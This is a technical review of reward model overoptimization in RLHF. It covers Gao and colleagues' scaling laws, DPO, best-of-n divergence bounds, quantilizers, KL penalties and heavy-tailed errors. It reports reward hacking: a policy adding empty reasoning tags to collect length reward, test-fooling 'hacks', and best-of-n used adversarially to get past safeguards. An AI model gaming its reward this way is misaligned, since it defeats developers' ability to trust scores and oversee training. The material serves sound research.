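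$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{RL}} - \beta_{\mathrm{RL}} \ln d) + \beta_{\mathrm{RL}}\, d \ln k$$

In the example, four stages would raise the gain at 55 nats from 1.48 to about 3.5. Gao and colleagues derived this result but did not test it, and they expect it to fail once the stages become too short. The result also leaves the α term unchanged, so new reward models of the same quality would not remove the loss from selecting on noise.

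### A larger policy did not overoptimize more

Gao and colleagues tested whether a more capable policy exploits a reward model's errors sooner. They optimized two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against a 12-million-parameter reward model. The gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was also almost the same. The larger policy started with a higher gold reward and gained less from optimization. The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter reward model.

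Under PPO, the larger policy moved a shorter distance than the smaller one in the same number of training steps.

This result fits better with the view that optimization strength depends on distance than with the view that capability by itself increases it, since both policies began to overoptimize at about the same distance from where they started. Gao and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the exact solution of the RLHF objective, in which the optimized policy is the reference policy reweighted by the reward. A larger model may provide a better reference policy without changing the reweighting.

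The evidence is thin, however. The comparison covers only two policy sizes, both small by current standards. It provides little evidence about a policy that can work out how its evaluator operates and choose its outputs accordingly. Gao and colleagues warn that their formulas may not hold under such adversarial behaviour.

### What a synthetic truth leaves out

Gao and colleagues treated a gold reward model as the truth and measured the mismatch between it and the proxy. They did not measure another mismatch that developers face, between the labels and what people actually want, and they call this omission the main limitation of their work.

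One of their examples illustrates the limitation. The table shows some of the answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" that best-of-n sampling selected with a 12-million-parameter proxy.

| n | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
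| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The usual answer is a sponge, but the gold model scores the pothole slightly higher. A person would probably say quality peaked at n = 10, while the gold reward is highest at n = 30,000. The smooth curves are averages over many prompts, but on this prompt the gold reward rises, falls and rises again.

The proxy and gold models may also share errors. Both use the GPT-3 architecture, and the researchers note that reward models can be substantially correlated. If both models overrate the same responses, the gold reward will keep rising where human approval would already be falling. The distance at which the gold reward peaked is therefore not safe for a system trained on human preferences.

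The gold model's labels were also unusually clean, because they never contradicted each other. Almost all the results come from one set of instructions, although the researchers saw similar curves in WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions with a web browser. The human evaluation by Stiennon and colleagues has far fewer measurements, but it shows that quality as people judge it can also rise and then fall.

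### The same curve without a separate reward model

Some newer methods train the policy directly on preference data. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the exact solution of the RLHF objective to express the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$$

β is again the penalty per nat of KL divergence. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, so the term with *Z(x)* cancels. DPO can then train the policy to give preferred responses a higher density ratio than rejected ones. The policy's log density ratio, multiplied by β, serves as an implicit reward model. The implicit reward averaged over the policy's responses is β times the KL divergence, so for a fixed β this average rises with the distance by definition.

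Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that overoptimization occurs even without a separate reward model to exploit. They trained Pythia language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data, with seven values of β for each size. They used DPO and two related methods: IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses, and SLiC, which stops widening the gap once it is large enough. GPT-4 judged how often each policy's summaries beat the ones in the dataset.

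With all three methods, win rates improved as the KL divergence grew, and then declined. When the constraint was loose, most runs did best after only a quarter of the training data. Similar trends appeared with another model, Gemma 2, and on a dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with a typical error half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well, and the best-of-n formula is a quadratic in *d*. The results therefore support a win rate that rises and then falls, and the use of the square root of the KL divergence, but they don't specifically support the logarithm. Neither formula can hold at every distance here, because both eventually give negative values, which are impossible for a win rate.

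The smallest policy moved furthest from the reference policy and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO. Gao and colleagues kept the reward model fixed when they enlarged the policy, so their earlier result on policy size does not necessarily contradict this one. In DPO and its relatives, the policy is also the implicit reward model, so enlarging one enlarges the other. The improvement may come from better generalization of the implicit reward, but this experiment cannot separate the effect of a larger policy from that of a larger reward model.

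Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the limited coverage of the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons of the first and second, with each preferred once. The DPO loss is lowest when these two responses have the same density ratio. The third response is unconstrained, so a policy that gives it almost all the probability fits the data as well as one that never produces it. Because real datasets cover only a tiny fraction of possible responses, many policies can fit the data while favoring responses outside it.

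Checking the implicit reward's accuracy on preference data did not reveal the problem, because among models of the same size that accuracy had no discernible relationship with the win rate. A developer would have to judge the policy's new outputs to find where quality peaks. The study used GPT-4 for those judgments, so it has some of the same weakness as a synthetic truth.

### Measurements with newer models

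Aouad and colleagues repeated the gold-model design in 2026 with newer and much larger models. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters and is based on Llama 3.3. The proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the reference policy is a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They drew 8,192 responses for each of 128 test prompts and measured the gold reward of best-of-n sampling at many values of n.

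The highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n tried rose only slowly with the amount of preference data, even with up to 300,000 training comparisons. This suggests, as the earlier curves do, that a given reward model supports only limited improvement. But a maximum exists whether the gold reward then falls or levels off, so this result is stronger evidence for a ceiling than for a decline.

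The measurements also stay fairly close to the reference policy. Best-of-n sampling with 8,192 responses reaches about 8 nats. The researchers approximated the exact solution of the RLHF objective by reweighting the same responses, but reweighting a pool of that size can reach at most about 9 nats. They did not train a policy, and they list policy training and human preferences as directions for future work. Their experiments therefore don't show whether current models follow the same curve at the much larger distances that reinforcement learning can reach.

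## How much optimization does best-of-n sampling apply?

Researchers usually use the number of samples to calculate how far best-of-n sampling moves a policy, and rarely measure the distance directly. For 8,192 responses, this calculation gives about 8 nats. The same reasoning gives the chi-squared divergence and the largest possible density ratio, which are more useful for judging how much damage a reward model's errors can do.

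### From the number of samples to a distance

For a given prompt, let *u* be the probability that a fresh response from the reference policy scores below a particular response. A response with *u* = 0.9 scores higher than 90% of the reference policy's responses. If scores vary continuously and no two responses tie, *u* is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for responses from the reference policy.

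Best-of-n sampling keeps the largest of n such values. All n of them fall below *u* with probability *u*ⁿ, so the one it keeps has the probability density n*u*ⁿ⁻¹. The reference policy's density is 1 everywhere, so this is also the density ratio:

$$w(u) = n\,u^{\,n-1}$$

The KL divergence is the average of ln *w* over the responses that best-of-n keeps. For those responses the average of ln *u* is −1/n, which gives

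$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The chi-squared divergence is the average of *w*² under the reference policy, minus one:

$$\chi^2 = \int_0^1 n^2 u^{2n-2}\,du - 1 = \frac{n^2}{2n-1} - 1 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence | Win rate over one reference response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 66.7% |
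| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 94.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 49.3 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 499 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 30,000 | 99.998% |

Measured by the evaluator's own scores, the best of n samples has a win rate of n/(n+1) against one more draw, because the best of all n + 1 draws is equally likely to be any one of them. Doubling n adds less than 0.7 nats of KL divergence but roughly doubles the chi-squared divergence.

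Best-of-n gets a lot of reward for the distance it moves. With Gaussian scores, the best of 16 responses averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the most any policy can average at the same KL divergence (1.84 nats) is 1.92. At n = 1,000 the figures are 3.24 and 3.44. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) explains this efficiency by showing that best-of-n is essentially RLHF with a transformed reward. The density ratio above can be written as n·e^{(n−1) ln u}, which is the exact solution of the standard objective when the reward is ln *u* and β is 1/(n − 1).

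The transformed reward depends only on a response's rank. Suppose the best good response scores 0.8. Best-of-n is no more likely to pick a bad response that scores 2 than if the same response had scored 1. In the earlier example with a KL penalty, a score of 2 instead of 1 made the policy collapse.

### When the formula overstates the distance

Many papers treated ln n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proved that it is only an upper bound. The paper's simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, 0 and 1, and an evaluator that prefers 1. Best-of-n returns 0 only if all n draws are 0, so for large n it almost always returns 1. This at most doubles the probability of 1, so the KL divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.91 nats.

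Their derivation arranges the possible responses by score along a line from 0 to 1, giving each response a length equal to its probability. Drawing a response is then equivalent to picking a random point on the line, and best-of-n takes the rightmost of n points. The formula gives the exact KL divergence for the points. Many points belong to the same response, and grouping outcomes cannot increase a KL divergence, so the formula is an upper bound for the responses. Mroueh later used the data processing inequality, a result of this kind, to extend the bound to models with continuous outputs.

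The size of the gap depends on how likely the model is to give the same response more than once. If no response has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ nats. For long free-form answers, where δ might be one in a billion, this bound is about 0.002 nats at n = 1,000. For short factual answers, the gap can be large. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", Beirami and colleagues found that the formula was already loose at around n = 20. They propose an estimate that also uses the probability of the selected response under the reference policy.

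Because the formula can only overstate the shift, published comparisons that used it understate how much best-of-n achieves per nat. The overstatement could also mislead a developer who treats a large n as evidence of a large shift, since on a question with few possible answers the policy may have stopped changing at a much smaller n.

### A cap on the density ratio, and quantilizers

The density ratio n*u*ⁿ⁻¹ is largest at *u* = 1, where it equals n. So best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely as it was under the reference policy, even when responses tie. If a response has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, its chance is at most one in 1,000 when n is 1,000.

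Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a similar cap as a safety measure before RLHF on language models existed. A system that maximizes expected utility may choose a bizarre and harmful action if its utility function omits something its operators care about. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, picks at random from the top fraction *q* of a base distribution of actions, ranked by expected utility. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

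Every action in the top fraction becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and every other action gets a probability of zero. For any cost *c* that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[w\,c] \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[c]$$

A quantilizer that picks from the top 10% therefore has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution. This bound holds even if nobody knows what the cost is or has written it down. The quantilizer also achieves the highest expected utility of any strategy with this guarantee, because it makes the best actions 10 times as likely as they are under the base distribution, which is the most the guarantee allows.

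Best-of-n gives the same guarantee with n in place of 1/*q*, but it optimizes less under the same cap. For example, a quantilizer with *q* = 1/16 has the same cap as best-of-16. The quantilizer wins 96.9% of comparisons with the reference policy and best-of-16 wins 94.1%, but the quantilizer's KL divergence from the reference policy is also higher, at ln 16 (2.77 nats) compared with 1.84 nats.

Sampling until a response passes a fixed threshold has the same effect as a quantilizer whose *q* is the share of reference responses that pass. Beirami and colleagues analysed this method as "rewind-and-repeat" and found that best-of-n has a higher win rate at equal KL. At 1.84 nats, rewind-and-repeat wins about 92% of comparisons. However, rewind-and-repeat gets more reward than best-of-n from the same number of samples, so the better choice depends on whether a developer wants to limit KL or compute.

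### A bounded distance is still not safe

The guarantee only limits how much worse the policy can be than the reference policy, which may not be enough. If the reference policy produces something disastrous once in 100,000 responses, best-of-1,000 may do so as often as once in 100. This upper limit is realistic because best-of-n tends to select responses that the reward model greatly overrates.

In the earlier example, one response in 10,000 is worthless, but the reward model scores it as 1. The model scores the rest correctly, and half of them are worth 0.8 and half 0.2. Best-of-n picks a worthless response whenever the n draws include at least one.

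| n | Chance of a misjudged response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 |
| 16 | 0.16% | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.29 |
| 60,000 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

At n = 16, the policy has almost all the available improvement and hardly any of the error. Increasing n further is mostly harmful, although the density ratio never exceeds n.

The cap also compounds over repeated choices. If a system takes ten actions in a row, each the best of 16 samples, the density ratio of the whole sequence can reach 16¹⁰, or about a trillion. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that much depends on how developers specify the base distribution.

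Staying near a safety-trained model does not guarantee harmless output, even when every response comes from that model. Beirami and colleagues point out that someone can use best-of-n to get past a model's safeguards by ranking its responses with an adversarial reward.

### How the possible loss grows with n

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) worked out how large n can safely be. They assume the reward model has a root-mean-square error of ε on the reference policy's responses to a prompt. They measure regret against a better policy that a developer would like to match, which need not be the best possible one.

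Their result depends on coverage, which they measure as the better policy's average density ratio over its own responses. This quantity *C* is one plus the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy. If the better policy gives only correct answers, in their original proportions, and the reference policy is correct one time in six, then *C* is 6. A high value means that the reference policy rarely produces the responses the developer wants. For rewards between 0 and 1, and n large enough relative to *C*, the regret satisfies

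$$\text{regret} \;\lesssim\; \frac{C \ln(1/\varepsilon)}{n} \;+\; \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where the symbol ≲ leaves out a constant factor. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second term grows, because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that the reward model badly overrates.

The second term has the same form as the Cauchy–Schwarz bound. For best-of-n, that bound's factor √(1 + χ²) is n/√(2n − 1), or about √(n/2). With ε = 0.01, as in the example, the average error is at most 0.03 at n = 16 and 0.22 at n = 1,000, where the actual average is about 0.095. Beyond n = 20,000, the bound exceeds 1 and no longer constrains the error.

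Even with the best choice of n, the guaranteed regret of best-of-n shrinks only in proportion to ε^{2/3}. The best possible method achieves regret of √(Cε²), up to a constant, so its regret shrinks in proportion to ε. Making the reward model eight times more accurate therefore cuts the guaranteed regret by a factor of four for best-of-n and eight for the best possible method. Huang and colleagues constructed problems in which best-of-n does perform this poorly. They add that in practice a developer may not be able to tell when n is too large, especially since the threshold can vary by prompt.

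Best-of-n does much better when the policy it has to match does not have a high density ratio on any single response. With a well-chosen n, its guarantee is then within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Questions with right and wrong answers meet this condition. The policy that gives only correct answers, in their original proportions, has the same density ratio for all of them, so its largest ratio equals its average.

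### Drawing more samples without optimizing harder

In best-of-n, the number of samples controls both how thoroughly the developer searches and how strongly the search favours high scores. Huang and colleagues separate the two with an algorithm they call InferenceTimePessimism. Pessimism here means being cautious about high scores that the evaluator may have got wrong. The algorithm works as follows:

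1. Draw n responses from the reference policy and score them.
2. Give each response the weight (*r* − λ)/β if its score *r* is above a threshold λ, and zero otherwise. Choose λ so that the average weight is 1.
3. Go through responses from the reference policy, accept each one with a probability proportional to its weight, and return the first one accepted.

The weight, which is the intended density ratio, grows linearly with the score. For scores between 0 and 1, it cannot go much above 1/β, however large n is. In the example with one misjudged response in 10,000, setting β to 0.05 puts λ at about 0.7. The responses worth 0.8 then get a weight of 2 and the misjudged ones a weight of 6. Misjudged responses therefore make up 0.06% of the output at any large n, whereas best-of-60,000 almost always returns a misjudged response.

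With the right β, the algorithm matches the best possible guarantee up to a constant, but that β depends on ε and *C*, which a developer may not know. For a fixed β, the guarantee no longer worsens as n grows, although true quality can still decline from an early peak towards the guaranteed level.

The researchers tested this on grade-school math problems from GSM8K, harder problems from MATH, and math and chemistry questions from the MMLU exam collection. They used four reward models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. With the smallest reward model on GSM8K, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell, while the pessimistic algorithm's accuracy kept rising. For the Phi-3-Mini model at n = 8,192, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the reference policy, and the pessimistic algorithm was 0.9% more accurate.

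The advantage mostly disappeared with better reward models. With the largest reward model on GSM8K, best-of-n gained 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm 12.4%. For Phi-3-Mini, the pessimistic algorithm had the higher average in eight of the 12 pairings of task and reward model, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic algorithm, because the researchers picked its best β while fixing n at 8,192 for best-of-n. They suspect the differences were small because these tasks score answers as right or wrong, and their theory predicts that best-of-n does well with such scoring.

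Best-of-8,192 beat the reference policy in 10 of the 12 pairings, and both exceptions involved the smallest reward model. These results suggest that the reward model's quality matters more at this distance than the choice between the two sampling methods.

Soft best-of-n separates the two roles of n more simply. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it as drawing n responses and choosing one at random, with probabilities proportional to e^{r/λ}. The temperature λ moves the result between ordinary best-of-n, when λ is near zero, and the reference policy, when λ is very large. As n grows, the result approaches the exact solution of the RLHF objective with β = λ, so extra samples bring the policy closer to a fixed target.

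For scores between 0 and 1, the remaining KL divergence from the target is at most sinh²(1/(2λ))/n. At λ = 0.2, 1,000 samples bring this bound below 0.04 nats. At λ = 0.05, the same guarantee would take more than 3 billion samples. Other methods approximate the same target. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) varies the number of samples at random and comes very close to the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves step by step from one candidate response to another. If λ is too low given the reward model's errors, the target is itself a bad policy, and more samples only bring any of these methods closer to it.

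### Equal KL does not mean equal optimization

Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as a very local search around the reference policy, with a KL divergence that grows roughly as ln n. In their reinforcement learning runs, which used PPO without a KL penalty, each step started from the policy the previous step produced, and KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of steps. Ten times as many samples therefore add about 2.3 nats, while ten times as many training steps multiply the KL divergence by about 100.

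If the updates keep going in a consistent direction, KL should grow with the square of the number of steps. The displacement then grows in proportion to the number of steps, and for small displacements KL is proportional to the displacement squared.

Best-of-n can only return a response sampled from the reference policy, while reinforcement learning can make a model frequently produce responses that the reference policy would never produce in practice.

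But reinforcement learning also uses more KL to get the same improvement. With best-of-n, the density ratio depends only on the score, so all of the KL comes from changes related to the reward. PPO can also spread KL over changes unrelated to the reward. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward rose and later fell at larger KL distances with PPO than with best-of-n. A developer who finds that best-of-n is still improving at 6 nats therefore learns little about the KL at which a PPO run will peak, even with the same reward model.

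Comparing PPO and best-of-n by proxy reward instead of KL made them look much more alike. But PPO at first needed a larger increase in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, and its gold reward later peaked at a higher level. The same proxy reward can therefore go with different true quality, depending on how the policy reached it. A safe proxy reward for one reward model is also hard to apply to another, because each model has its own zero point and scale.

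## Does a KL penalty keep the policy where the reward model can be trusted?

A KL penalty depends only on how unusual the policy's responses are under the reference policy, not on where the reward model is accurate. It therefore protects against the reward model's errors only if exploiting them requires a large KL divergence. The penalty has a sound theoretical basis and often improves results, but some serious failures occur at very low KL divergence.

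### The penalty as Bayesian inference

Without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes the expected score gives the single highest-scoring response every time. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) call this distribution collapse. It would happen even with a perfect reward model. In practice, the text becomes repetitive and less fluent.

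With the penalty, the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by e^{r/β}. Korbak and colleagues point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior, e^{r/β} as the evidence, and the optimized policy as the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates the proof for an AI agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of states it passes through during a task.

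On this reading, β determines how strongly a score counts as evidence. In the earlier example with one misjudged response in 10,000, the prior odds of a misjudged response against one worth 0.8 are about 1 to 5,000. The reward model scores the misjudged response 0.2 higher, and at β = 0.02 that gap multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The posterior odds are then about 4.4 to 1 in favour of the misjudged response. The update follows Bayes' rule exactly, but it favours the wrong response because the reward model's score is wrong.

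Korbak and colleagues take the reward model as given and acknowledge that policies can exploit its errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why changing β doesn't solve this. It splits the score into a true part and a spurious part, which are in the same exponent, so β divides both by the same number. If a bad response outscores a good one because of the spurious part, every value of β shifts the odds towards the bad response, and a larger β only shifts them less.

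### Choosing β to reach a target distance

A fixed β does not fix the distance, because the distance also depends on the scores. Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target KL divergence and adjusted β during training to reach it. Lambert gives their rule:

$$\beta_{\text{new}} = \Big(1 + \frac{e}{10}\Big)\,\beta_{\text{old}}, \qquad e = \frac{K}{T} - 1$$

Here *K* is the policy's current KL divergence and *T* is the target. The rule keeps *e* between −0.2 and 0.2, so β changes by at most 2% per update. If the policy is too far away, β rises and pulls it back, although doubling β takes at least 35 updates. Runs with different random seeds end up at about the same distance, which makes them easier to compare.

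But the rule only enforces a distance that the developer has already chosen, whether or not that distance is safe.

### Is the penalty better than stopping early?

Gao and colleagues tested the penalty with a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each. The gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the strength of the penalty. The penalty did make the gold reward level off sooner. They compare this to early stopping, which means ending training before it does damage.

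The penalty increased the proxy reward at a given distance. This agrees with the theory, since the standard KL-penalized objective maximizes proxy reward for a given KL divergence. If the reward model's errors were independent Gaussian noise, some of the extra reward would reflect real improvement. No improvement was measurable, which suggests that most of the extra reward came from errors.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. Even in their runs without a KL penalty, PPO discouraged large moves away from a recent version of the policy, which indirectly slowed the drift from the starting point. They did not know why this seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty.

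Other experiments show benefits from the penalty. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy reward and improved the win rate. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a penalty than without one. These results are consistent with those of Gao and colleagues, because a penalty that works like early stopping would also beat a run that continues too long.

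*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) compares the KL penalty with early stopping. The researchers stopped training when a detector found signs of reward hacking. With the same standard reward model, early stopping gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, than the KL penalty did. They attribute the difference to the penalty restricting what the policy can learn.

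Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) also had not seen a KL penalty improve performance, so they left it out of their main runs in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge and trained smaller judges on its scores. When the smaller judges scored responses without reasoning first, the policies' proxy scores rose while their gold scores eventually fell.

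A KL penalty may also help for reasons unrelated to the reward model's accuracy. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. The model also learned to add empty reasoning tags to collect a reward for length, so stable training doesn't mean the policy is earning its reward in the intended way.

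### What the penalty preserves

If the reward is pass or fail, the reweighting formula multiplies every passing response by the same factor. The optimal policy therefore keeps the reference policy's proportions among the responses that pass. If 5% of the reference policy's passing responses are hacks that fool the test, 5% of the optimal policy's passing responses are hacks, whatever the value of β.

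A KL penalty pulls the policy towards the reference policy's share of hacks, which can be better or worse than training without a penalty. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training suppressed the hacks and reached 97.8% accuracy. Raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 removed the suppression and cut accuracy to 82.1%. In other settings, unpenalized training greatly increased the share of hacks, so the pull towards the reference policy would be an advantage.

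*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" because it limits the damage from a faulty reward model but doesn't repair the model. *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe for long mathematical reasoning, omits the penalty on the grounds that the policy has to move far from its starting point anyway.

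In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to keep the policy where the reward model is accurate without keeping it close to the reference policy. They assume that similar responses have similar true quality, so if the score changes sharply between two similar responses, the reward model must be wrong about at least one. Their method penalizes large gradients, which steers training away from narrow peaks in the score.

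The method did better than a KL penalty in their experiments with reward models, rule-based rewards and AI judges. They also found that resetting the reference policy during training led the policy to regions where the reward model was more accurate, so staying near the starting point was not essential. However, their proof assumes continuous actions, while text consists of discrete tokens. They also don't show that the method avoids broad regions where the reward model is consistently wrong.

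### A rare flaw costs little KL

KL is an average over the policy's responses, so a change that affects few of them adds little to it. Suppose the reference policy produces some flaw with probability *q*, and the optimized policy produces it with probability *a*. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL} = a \ln\frac{a}{q} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-q}$$

The table uses *q* = 0.0001.

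| How often the policy produces the flaw | Density ratio | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.0014 |
| 1% | 100 | 0.036 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 3.9 |
| 100% | 10,000 | 9.2 |

A policy that always produces the flaw uses 9.2 nats, nearly all of a 10-nat budget. A policy that produces it 1% of the time uses only 0.036 nats, although the flaw is now 100 times as common. A developer who watches the KL divergence during training would not notice such a small change. A 1% rate may not matter if the flaw is a poor choice of words, but it is far too high if the flaw is a command that deletes a user's files.

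The reward model only has to overrate the flaw slightly for this to happen. At β = 0.05, if it scores flawed responses 0.23 above the others, the optimal policy produces the flaw 1% of the time.

The penalty also averages over prompts, so a flaw that appears only on certain prompts adds little to it. If the policy always produces the flaw on one prompt in 100 and behaves normally on the rest, the average KL divergence is about 0.09 nats.

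### Heavy-tailed errors

In the example above, the flaw has a fixed score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what happens when rare responses can have arbitrarily high scores. They write the proxy reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true reward and *X* is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above *x* falls more slowly than any exponential:

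$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\,\Pr(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for every } t > 0$$

In their first theorem, they prove that if scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, another distribution can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. They choose a high threshold *t* and raise the probability of scores above it to *c*/*t*, which adds at least about *c* to the average score. As *t* increases, the change affects fewer responses, and the KL divergence goes to zero.

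For example, suppose scores start at 1 and the probability of a score above *t* is 1/*t*³. The table shows the result for *c* = 10.

| Threshold *t* | Share of responses above *t* after the change | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 15 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 0.020 | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 15 |

With Gaussian scores, the most a policy could gain at 0.0003 nats is about 0.02 standard deviations.

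The second theorem covers light-tailed quantities, whose extreme values are rarer. At a given KL divergence, their average can rise only by a limited amount, which shrinks to zero as the divergence does. The third theorem extends the first to language models, which generate text token by token and receive a reward for the complete response.

Together, the theorems imply that if true reward is light-tailed and the errors make the proxy heavy-tailed, a policy can get arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying very close to the reference policy and earning no more true reward than it. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They show that it can also happen without a KL penalty, when responses are selected for scoring above a proxy threshold. If the errors are independent of true reward and have sufficiently heavier tails, the gain in true reward from this selection shrinks to zero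 as the threshold rises.

### The light-tailed case requires independence

Their fourth theorem gives the more hopeful case. If the true reward and the error are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and true reward has no upper limit, true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. The reweighting factor explains why:

$$e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\, e^{X/\beta}$$

When *X* and *V* are independent, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of *V*. If the tails are thin enough to keep the averages finite, the true reward rises exactly as it would with a perfect reward model.

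Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate it. They also show that the weaker assumption that errors average zero at every level of true reward is not enough, even when the errors have thin tails. Suppose true reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. For responses within one standard deviation of the average true reward, the reward model's errors are thin-tailed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. All other responses have no error. Extremely high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary responses with large errors, so selecting for higher and higher scores eventually brings the average true reward back to where it started.

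### Are real reward models heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a model based on Pythia with 1.4 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the generated texts looked approximately Gaussian. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous but consistent with light tails.

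Random samples rarely include extreme cases, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but its log probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The divergence is this large because the chat model would practically never produce the sequence. Exploiting the flaw in the earlier table took much less divergence because the reference policy already produced it once in 10,000 responses.

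The tests are reassuring about these two models, but they don't rule out heavy tails. A sample of 16,000 texts would probably miss an event that happens once in a million, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Light-tailed scores also don't prove that the errors are light-tailed, though they suggest it.

If light tails are typical, heavy tails don't explain the decline in gold reward that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is dependence between error and true reward, since optimizing for high error may bring out features that people dislike. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

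Even with heavy-tailed errors, training may not reach the low-KL failures. Kwa and colleagues expect that under an ordinary penalty, reward and distance would more likely grow together. They are more worried about a KL cap or an adaptive β, because once the distance is fixed, a policy can still raise its score by making a few responses more extreme and stay within the limit by letting the others get worse. This is a conjecture based on a simple model.

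Limiting the reward to a fixed range would prevent unlimited gains, but it can cause other problems. A stock-trading system, for example, would receive the same reward for a large loss as for an enormous one if both fell below the range.

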